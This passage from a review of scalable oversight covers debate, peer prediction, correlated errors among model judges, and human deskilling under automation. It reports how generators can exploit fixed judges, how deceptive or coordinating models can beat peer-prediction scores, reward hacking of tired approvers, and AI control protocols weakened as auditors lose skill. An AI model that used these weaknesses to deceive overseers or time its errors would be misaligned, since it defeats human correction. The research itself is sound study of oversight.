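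Some tricks would be easy to remove. Anyone can see that a solution shouldn't contain remarks in the judge's name, and a few hundred labelled examples might teach the judge to ignore them. The miscounted letters are harder to remove, because the person labelling that solution has to know that 128 is wrong. Updating the judge therefore corrects the errors people can recognise and leaves the generator free to exploit the rest. A developer could bring in a newer model as judge, but would need some assurance that this model was trustworthy, as in nested oversight.

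Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation will expose flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent it is. They prefer debate to frequent updates of that source because the critic improves along with the generator without needing new labels. The two approaches can be combined. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), for example, used arguments from strong debaters to train the weak supervisor.

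### Outside mathematics

All four experiments used tasks with known answers. Debate is meant for tasks without them, such as open-ended research or judging whether code will be easy to maintain. On those tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive.

Setting up the game would also be harder on a task with no known answers. The DeepMind researchers added a word limit because they could see accuracy collapse without one. Without known answers, they would have seen only that the critic was winning, which could equally mean that the solutions were bad. They suggest training small models and using a more powerful model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the known answers. The measurements would then reflect that model's systematic errors.

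Mathematics may have been harder than other tasks in one respect, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. Even after finding a fault, the judge often had to work out the answer too. A critic's objection could do more to decide the verdict in tasks where a single fault is enough to reject the work, as with the double payment in the refund program.

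People could not replace the judge in this kind of training, because it needs eight votes on every solution and may involve records millions of tokens long. Kenton and colleagues instead expect people to write the debate rules, audit samples of the results and adjust the rules when something goes wrong. The auditors would still have to recognise convincing wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

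## Can peers check each other without a judge?

Unlike debate, peer prediction doesn't require the weaker party to decide who is right. In the refund example, the manager would ask two senior engineers, Alice and Bob, to review a change separately, and would pay each for a report that helps predict what the other says.

### Paying for a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for opinions that are hard to check, such as product ratings and reviews of academic papers. Each rater reports only what they observed. The system uses that report to forecast another rater's report, then scores the forecast when the other report comes in. It uses a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect the best score when they state the probabilities they really believe.

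Suppose half of all changes are faulty, and each engineer classifies 90% of them correctly, with independent mistakes. If Alice finds a change faulty, Bob will also find it faulty with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without her report, the probability would be 0.5. One suitable score for Alice is

score = ln P(Bob's report | Alice's report) − ln P(Bob's report).

She gets ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49 when the reports match and ln(0.18/0.5) = −1.02 when they differ. If she is honest, she expects 0.82 × 0.49 − 0.18 × 1.02 = 0.22. If she reports the opposite of what she found, she expects −0.75. So honesty is her best strategy as long as Bob is honest, and the same holds for him. Honesty by both is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

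Other equilibria can exist. If Alice and Bob both report "fine" without reading anything, their reports always match. A system that still assumes honest reports would score them 0.49 each time, more than twice the score for honest work. Newer methods can avoid this by calculating the probabilities from the participants' actual reports. Since Bob always reports "fine", Alice's report doesn't help predict his, and her score is zero.

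### The layperson's rule

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. Qiu and colleagues began a talk on the paper at the ICLR 2026 conference with a simpler rule, meant to help a layperson tell which of two people is the greater expert.

Their example is the question of how many times a circle of radius 1 turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, because going round the larger circle adds one turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. The question appeared in the SAT, the American college entrance test, in 1982, and the person who set it got it wrong.

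The layperson asks two people, Alice and Bob, for an answer and a guess at what the other will say. Suppose Alice answers 4 and expects Bob to say 3, while Bob answers 3 and expects Alice to say 3 too. Alice predicted Bob's answer but he didn't predict hers, so the layperson picks Alice's. The reasoning is that someone with more information can predict what a less informed person would conclude, but not the other way round.

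Anyone can beat this rule by answering 17 and predicting that the other person will say 3. The rule therefore works only if people are honest, and even then it can fail. Someone who sincerely arrives at 5 by mistake, and knows that most people say 3, would also pass. Qiu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs and reasons perfectly from the evidence, so that people disagree only because they have different information. But real experts often disagree because one of them has reasoned badly.

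### Source, target and expert

The full method asks each participant for a single answer, and another model turns that answer into a prediction. There are three roles:

- The source is the participant whose answer receives the score.
- The target is the participant whose answer has to be predicted.
- The expert estimates how likely the target's answer is, first without the source's answer and then with it.

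The source's score has the same form as Alice's. If its answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If a misleading answer lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the source loses 0.69. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so the method also works on answers with several hundred words of reasoning. Participants take turns in the first two roles, so there are 16 rounds with four participants and one expert.

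Despite its name, the expert can be much weaker than the participants. It never has to say whether an answer is right.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and the most rewarding one, if everyone starts with the same beliefs. If beliefs differ, honesty is still almost the best strategy when the groups of participants and experts are both large and varied enough. A sufficient size for each group is

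16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L limits how far people's starting beliefs can differ, ε is the most anyone could gain by lying, |A| is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I = L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a question with four options needs about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Free text of up to about 1,000 characters needs about 1.6 million of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, far fewer than the theorem requires, so the theorem can't explain its result. Smaller groups may still do well in practice.

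### Tests across capability gaps

Qiu and colleagues tested resistance to deception by instructing some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then measuring how well the scores separated the two groups. The participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 0.135 to 7 billion. For comparison, models of the same sizes as the experts served as ordinary judges, rating each answer directly.

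The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong expert can predict the target's answer without help, so the source makes little difference. A weak expert has to rely on the source, so a misleading answer harms its prediction more.

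The size gap between the expert and the participants doesn't fully explain the results. With an expert of 0.36 billion parameters and participants of 3 billion, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions. The rate was also 80% with an expert of 7 billion and participants of 1.5 billion, even though the expert was the larger model. With an expert of 3 billion and participants of 7 billion, it was 44%, below the 50% expected by chance.

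Peer prediction might also just reward whatever most participants say. Qiu and colleagues found the same overall trend when they mixed models from different families, and when they used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary RLHF. But in a group of four with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive participants scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the group. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

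An honest answer can be wrong, so Qiu and colleagues also measured how well each score predicted correctness. The participants in this test had between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives correlations, where 0 means the score is unrelated to whether an answer is right.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
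| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than judging with most of the small models but worse with the large ones. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, high-scoring answers were more likely to be wrong. All the correlations are low, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no label. But even with such a label, a score that cleanly separated right from wrong answers would usually have a correlation well above 0.24.

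The correlation between average score and average accuracy, across models and topics, also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher accuracy tended to go with lower scores.

### Restoring a deceptive model

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first damaged a model with 8 billion parameters by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the one with the higher peer prediction score in each pair. The expert had just 135 million parameters. The model regained most of its lost accuracy, and did better than when it was trained on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

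The same training made little difference to an undamaged model. It seems to have restored abilities the damaged model already had, without teaching it to answer questions that its peers get wrong. The set-up also helped, because only one of the four model copies giving answers had instructions to deceive.

### Repeated runs instead of a second worker

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) also removes the second engineer. An AI system can review the same change many times, so its additional reviews can take the place of a peer's. A critic decides which answers count as the same, for example whether "pays twice" and "duplicate refund" describe one fault or two.

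The score measures how much information a report carries about the task. The unit is the nat, and the result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Suppose again that half of all changes are faulty and the worker gets 10% of them wrong at random. Let h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) be the uncertainty that an error rate of e creates. A report then carries

ln 2 − h(0.1) = 0.37 nats

about whether the change is faulty. Two runs disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so they share only

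ln 2 − h(0.18) = 0.22 nats,

which is also the score that Alice expected for honest work. Comparing two reports includes the noise in both of them, and so understates what either says about the task.

Robertson's procedure estimates the larger figure without knowing any right answers. The developer takes one report and reruns the worker on the same change until the report comes up again, on run s. The developer also runs the worker on randomly chosen changes until the same report appears, on run r. The payment is

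(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(r − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(s − 1)),

where a sum with no terms is zero. If the report recurs on the first rerun and first appears on the third random change, the payment is 1.5. Individual payments vary a lot, but Robertson proves that their average is the information in the report, here 0.37. The example needs five runs on average, including the original one.

The result is purely theoretical. It requires the runs to be independent once the task is fixed and the worker to behave the same way in every run, regardless of what happened in earlier ones.

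### What a high score establishes

Suppose a model reports "fine" when it finds a fault and "faulty" when it doesn't. Nine in ten of its reports are now wrong, but they still carry 0.37 nats of information, because anyone who knew about the swap could reverse it. The model therefore gets the same score as it would if it reported honestly.

The same problem affects scores that compare different participants. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) considers devices that jointly train a model without sharing their data. If every participant calls cats dogs and dogs cats, the pattern of reports is identical to the honest one, and no peer prediction method can detect the swap without outside information. In the paper's scheme, honest reporting earns the highest reward as long as fewer than half of the participants adopt the same swap, but swapping earns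 the most once more than half do.

With repeated runs, a model could even do better by giving an irrelevant answer, such as whether the change has an odd number of lines. If half of all changes do, this report carries 0.69 nats of information, nearly twice as much as the careful reviewer's. Robertson's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to workers who distort the answer they reached, not to workers who answer a different question.

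Repeated runs also miss systematic errors. A model that never recognises a double payment will approve it on every run and score better than one that catches it half the time. A real peer has an advantage here because Alice's remarks about line counts would not help anyone predict Bob's honest review, and Bob may recognise a fault that she always overlooks.

Models that coordinated on false answers could defeat all of these scores.

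### Where someone still has to know the truth

Qiu and colleagues advise developers to try several models as the expert on a small set of tasks with known answers and keep the one that works best. This step is essential because the correlations were negative with some experts and some subjects. As with debate, the test tasks have to resemble the real ones.

If a developer already knows some of the answers, a simpler method may be better. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) considered students who mark one another's work while a teaching assistant re-marks some of it. Students whose marks are checked earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant, and everyone else gets a fixed reward. Gao and colleagues showed that this gives stronger incentives, with fewer checks, than a large set of peer prediction methods.

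When reviews are rarely checked, the reward for accuracy must be large. Suppose a careful review costs an engineer $20 worth of effort and raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. If the company checks 5% of reviews, being careful raises the chance of earning the bonus by only 0.05 × 0.4 = 2 percentage points, so the bonus has to exceed $1,000. This scheme can work if the checker makes random mistakes, but not if the mistakes are systematic.

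### Errors that checkers share

Using several checkers helps only if they miss different things. If two checkers each miss a share p of all faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. Out of 1,000 faults, the first checker would miss 100, and the second would catch 90 of those in the independent case but only 45 in the correlated one.

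*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

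Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent checkers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If two checkers with the same accuracy agree on 91%, CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5, which matches the correlated pair above. On questions with more options, CAPA also accounts for which wrong answer each model leaned towards, and how strongly.

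Goel and colleagues found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). They also found that in weak-to-strong training, student models gained more from teacher models whose mistakes differed from their own.

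### How many opinions a panel is worth

Statisticians express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of votes. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

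The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of this shortfall, even with access to the right answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and people disagree on many of the questions, so some of these errors are debatable.

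*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs of responses, each with one response known to be better.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
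| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. The errors of small and leading models were barely correlated (0.07). Mixed panels of small and leading models gave the most independent votes, but the three leading models' majority vote was still the most accurate. On a second set of questions, about safety, the three leading models did worse as a panel (68.0%) than they did individually on average (71%), and the mixed panel did best (71.3%).

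*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an extra vote matters only when the others are nearly tied, so a check that adds little on average may still be valuable in those cases. Running the refund program could be such a check, because it provides a different kind of evidence from another reading of the code.

### Are models becoming more alike?

More accurate models seem to share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and found that models from different developers were more similar in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues estimated that the rate at which two models agree on wrong answers on HELM rises by about 13 percentage points when both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but by only 2 points when they have the same developer.

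Both studies compare stronger and weaker models, and neither follows the same developers over time. *Three Ceilings* (2026), which models markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones but does not test this. Hossain and colleagues couldn't identify the cause of the high correlation among leading models. One possible cause was the reinforcement learning used to train such models, but when the team trained three small models this way, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

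Wrong labels in the answer key could explain part of the pattern. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If two judges were each wrong 5% of the time, independently, and 4% of the labels were wrong, their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.40. Each would have a correlation of only 0.08 with a judge that is right 66% of the time, close to what Hossain and colleagues found between leading and small models. They checked that random label errors barely affect the result for their small models, but the strongest models make so few errors that wrong labels matter far more. Label errors are a weaker explanation for the safety questions, where the leading models were wrong about 29% of the time and had a correlation of 0.60. On those questions, the models may share a standard that differs from the annotators'.

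Fewer errors can get through even when the correlation is higher. By the table's figures, two of the small models would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, and two of the three leading models on about 5%. But the second small model would be right on 53% of the pairs the first got wrong, compared with only 40% for the second leading model. As models improve, a second model may therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that remain, which are also the ones people are least likely to find.

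### Discussion followed by a vote

Peers could also talk to each other before deciding. Du and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. They reported better results on arithmetic and factual questions. They called the method multiagent debate, although no copy had a side to defend and there was no judge.

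In a later paper, *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li compared discussion with a simple majority vote on the first answers, and found that the vote alone produced most of the gain. They also proved, for a simplified model of discussion, that exchanging answers doesn't raise the participants' expected accuracy.

A gain from majority voting is easily mistaken for a gain from discussion. Suppose five models are each right 60% of the time, independently. A majority vote is right 68% of the time. If the models then discuss the question and all adopt the majority answer, each model's accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but the group's answer is the same as before. Voting helps less when models share errors, as in Kohli's panel.

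Discussion can also make answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that models often gave up correct answers after reading a peer's mistaken reasoning. Carro and colleagues' panels of identical judges showed a similar tendency to conform.

Even harmless conformity takes information away from the overseer. In the example with five models, the majority is right 88% of the time when the first vote is unanimous and 60% of the time when it splits three to two. After a discussion in which everyone joins the majority, every vote is unanimous, and the manager can no longer tell from the votes which answers need a closer look. Recording the votes before the discussion would preserve this information, but it wouldn't help when all five models begin with the same mistake.

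## Do human overseers lose the skill to check?

Suppose the software company buys an automated checker that finds most faults in code changes. Reviews get quicker, and the senior engineers read less code themselves. Two years later, the checker stops working for a month. The company planned for the engineers to go back to reviewing changes by hand if this happened, but nobody has tested whether they still can.

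*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the same problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But watching doesn't maintain the skills needed to take over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long time only watching, may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person takes over, so the job then needs more skill than normal operation does.

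Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had once done the work by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because they give people the least practice.

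She also saw a problem that practice can't fix, the capability gap. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

### Deferring, losing track and losing skill

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, separate three reasons why a human check can fail.

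A reviewer who could have found a fault may miss it because she defers to a checking tool that flagged nothing, much as people accepted GPT-4's answers in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. Experts do this too, and knowing about the danger doesn't reliably prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of doctors, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

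A reviewer may also lose track of the situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Even a skilled engineer doesn't get that time when she has to take over an AI agent's half-finished work.

The reviewer may instead have lost the skill to check, or never learned it. She knows the situation and wants to decide for herself, but doesn't recognise the fault.

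These failures need different remedies. Asking a reviewer to write down her own verdict before she sees the tool's may reduce deference, but it won't restore skills she has lost. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a related distinction between the jobs an overseer might have. An overseer who takes over from a failed system must know the current situation, while one who checks for errors must be able to recognise them. The most demanding job is to make the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, which also requires the person to know when to trust the system.

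### Evidence from colonoscopy

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Clinics track how often each doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

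The study was observational, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection. There were only 19 doctors, and the study didn't report how long they spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled. The doctors may also have searched less carefully when the AI was off, which would be a change in effort rather than skill.

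In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through about 5,000 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rougher measure than adenoma detection.

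| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first stage and the last. Six of the 13 doctors did worse at the end, five did better and two stayed about the same.

This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

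Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the different results. Budzyń's team measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after the AI was gone. The loss might therefore be temporary. A temporary loss would matter less to a clinic that gives up its AI than to one whose AI fails without warning, because the second clinic needs its doctors to perform well unaided on the first day.

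Another study found that unaided detection held steady even while the AI was in use. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who were already good at unaided detection kept improving. Patients went in equal numbers to rooms with and without AI, so the doctors probably got plenty of unaided practice. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and wasn't randomised. Pedersen and colleagues add that ordinary learning over three years could confound the comparison.

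By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but this was a retrospective study of six people.

Routine AI use may make clinicians in some clinics temporarily worse at detection without AI. The evidence doesn't show that this happens generally or that any loss lasts.

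### Evidence from pilots and learners

Checking code or research takes judgement more than dexterity, and judgement may fade faster. Gan and Gan cite simulator tests by Casner and others (2014), in which pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. They also cite a study of 126 airline pilots, in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well a pilot flew a precise manual approach than total flying experience was. Pilots who practise more may differ in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to treat a reviewer's years of experience as proof that she can still do the job.

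Randomised experiments provide evidence about people who are still learning. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved participants' results while they had it, but without it they did worse and were more likely to give up. Because participants were assigned at random, the AI probably caused the difference. But the trials measured short-term effects, so they don't show whether a specialist with twenty years' experience would lose her skill.

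*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. In a final round without AI, people who had earlier asked for its help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so the gap may partly reflect that those who found the puzzles hard asked more often. The study also found that people's scores with AI overstated how well they would later do alone, so an employer who sees only assisted work could overestimate what people can do without it.

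AI assistance seems to affect learning differently depending on how people use it. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) that found this among people learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code.

Few studies follow the same people over time. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users in three waves and describes an erosion of skill. By the third wave, AI consultation on difficult problems had reached 74%, and participants' confidence that they could verify the AI's help on complex tasks was 59%. But participants rated their own confidence, which can fall because they have lost ability or because they have learned how hard the task is.

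In the long run, failing to learn how to check could matter more than forgetting how. A senior engineer who stops reviewing code by hand already has the skill, but the junior engineer who replaces her in ten years may never have learned it. A test that looks for decline in each person would miss this.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent works faster than its user can follow and keeps asking for permission to continue. The user also wants the job finished, so approval becomes a habit. Developers who supervise coding agents start to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. They do less of the analysis themselves and become worse at it.

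Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent learns to produce whatever a tired user approves, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next set of approvals is worse. This is reward hacking in which the overseer misses more over time, whereas the judge in DeepMind's training experiments stayed the same.

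Developers report approving things out of fatigue, but the evidence above for lasting loss of skill is mixed, and nobody has measured the whole loop in a deployed system. The slogan is also broader than the argument requires. Reviewers who work out for themselves whether a change is correct are practising the skill of checking, so the damage comes from reviews in which they rely on the tool's answer instead.

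One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already running. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Another objection is that better training will make agents trustworthy enough to need no supervision. They reply, more convincingly, that training on human preferences depends on the approvals whose quality is in doubt.

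### Why a better checker can leave people less skilled

A company can lose skill without anyone being careless. Gan and Gan show this with a model of an organisation that decides how much human "verification capacity" to pay for, meaning the ability to detect a specified error without the usual automated check.

In the model, evidence from people and evidence from the checker add up. Let K be the reviewers' skill and C the information that the checker supplies. In Gan and Gan's numerical example, the probability of catching an error is

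P(catch) = Φ(√(0.25 + K + C) − 1.645).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The 0.25 stands for what people can see without special training, and the 1.645 means that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work. The formula gives these results when skill rises from 1 to 2:

| Checker | Caught with K = 1 | Caught with K = 2 | Gain from the extra skill |
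|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (C = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |
| Weak (C = 2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 points |
| Not working (C = 0) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 points |

With the strong checker, the overseers' extra skill adds almost nothing unless the checker fails, when it helps a great deal. Failures are uncommon, so a company that weighs the cost of training against the expected harm from missed errors will train its overseers less.

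Gan and Gan then have the company make this decision repeatedly. Skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it, and a working checker has a 3% chance of failing each period. The next table shows what happens when the checker fails after a long time in service.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught 10 periods later |
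|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These percentages are model outputs, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the table shows that a better checker can leave a company more exposed, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is.

The company with the strong checker counts all the harm from missed errors and foresees the loss of skill. Over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the weak checker, but during checker failures it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. This trade-off is reasonable if errors arrive at random, but it would be a bad one against an AI system that could choose when to make errors, since 78.5% of errors get through when the strong checker first fails. Gan and Gan calculate that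 the company could guarantee catching at least half of all errors at any time for about 15% more than its lowest possible cost.

A company that doesn't bear all the harm from its mistakes keeps even less skill. With the intermediate checker, a company that bears 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for a company that bears all of it.

The result depends on people and the checker doing much the same job. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by finding odd patterns that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could give a company reason to train more people. The model also assumes that the company notices the failure. If the checker stops catching one kind of fault and nobody notices, the engineers go on trusting it.

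### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining people after the checker fails takes time, and decisions made in the meantime depend on the skill they already have. In an example from Gan and Gan, a company needs a skill level of 1 at every decision. Skill falls by 10% per period, and new training takes effect only in the fourth period after the failure, so the company has to make the present decision and the next three with its existing skill.

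If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729, so it meets the requirement only once. If it starts at K, it has 0.9³ × K left at the fourth decision, and this must be at least 1. So

K = 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

The company needs about 37% more skill than the task requires. If training took eight periods to take effect, the company would need 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09, times the required skill. The 10% loss per period is again an assumption, and the reserve can be smaller if reviewing by hand during the failure restores some skill or if qualified help arrives sooner.

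A company can also ask less of its reviewers while the checker is down. In the model, reviewers who catch 21.5% of errors would catch 50.6% if the company let them reject 20% of sound work instead of 5%. The company could also postpone risky changes, use a second checker or suspend the service. Bainbridge likewise thought that a process should shut down automatically if doing so is cheap and simple, without waiting for a person to find the fault.

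In one kind of AI control protocol, a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious outputs for people to audit, and the analysis assumes that an audit exposes any attack. Gan and Gan point out that such a protocol can become less safe as auditors lose skill, even if the model and the number of audits stay the same. In their example, the company with the intermediate checker keeps less than a sixth of the skill needed to catch 99% of attempts without the checker.

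### Which skills each structure still exercises

None of these studies followed users of amplification, debate or peer prediction for months, so the claims below are inferred from how the methods divide the work.

Amplification has people answer small questions, split tasks and combine the answers. A reviewer who spends her days on eight-line pieces of the refund program should stay good at reading short passages, but she gets little practice seeing how distant parts affect each other, which she needs to catch the double payment. Splitting and combining would exercise that ability, but in iterated amplification a model takes over most of that work. If her skill declined, any new examples she gave the model would be worse, and the model would learn from them.

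In a debate, people give few verdicts, each on a narrow point that a debater has already singled out. The manager practises following and testing objections, but not looking for faults that nobody has mentioned, because the opposing debater does that. If the opponent later misses a fault, or has learned to ignore it, the manager is poorly prepared to find it herself. She might learn something from watching experts criticise each other's arguments, though Carro and colleagues found no reliable evidence that a debate helped people with a related question.

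People who audit a model judge during debate training have a harder job than the judge because they have to catch the errors it missed. They also get less practice.

With peer checking, people may not have to give any verdicts except when developers need test tasks with known answers. They would be much like Bainbridge's operators, who seldom had to act but had to act well when they did. Someone who prepares one set of test tasks a year is unlikely to stay as skilled at checking as someone who reviews every day.

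In nested oversight, people regularly check only the first model in the chain. They may stay good at judging that model, but this skill will be of limited use if they have to step in and judge the fourth.

How much lost skill matters depends on the overseers' role. The manager could never read code, so she can't lose that skill by relying on debate. Lost skill is a danger when a company's safety plan counts on people to take over, set the standard or audit the results, but they no longer get the practice they need under the oversight method.

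### Practice, tests and planted errors

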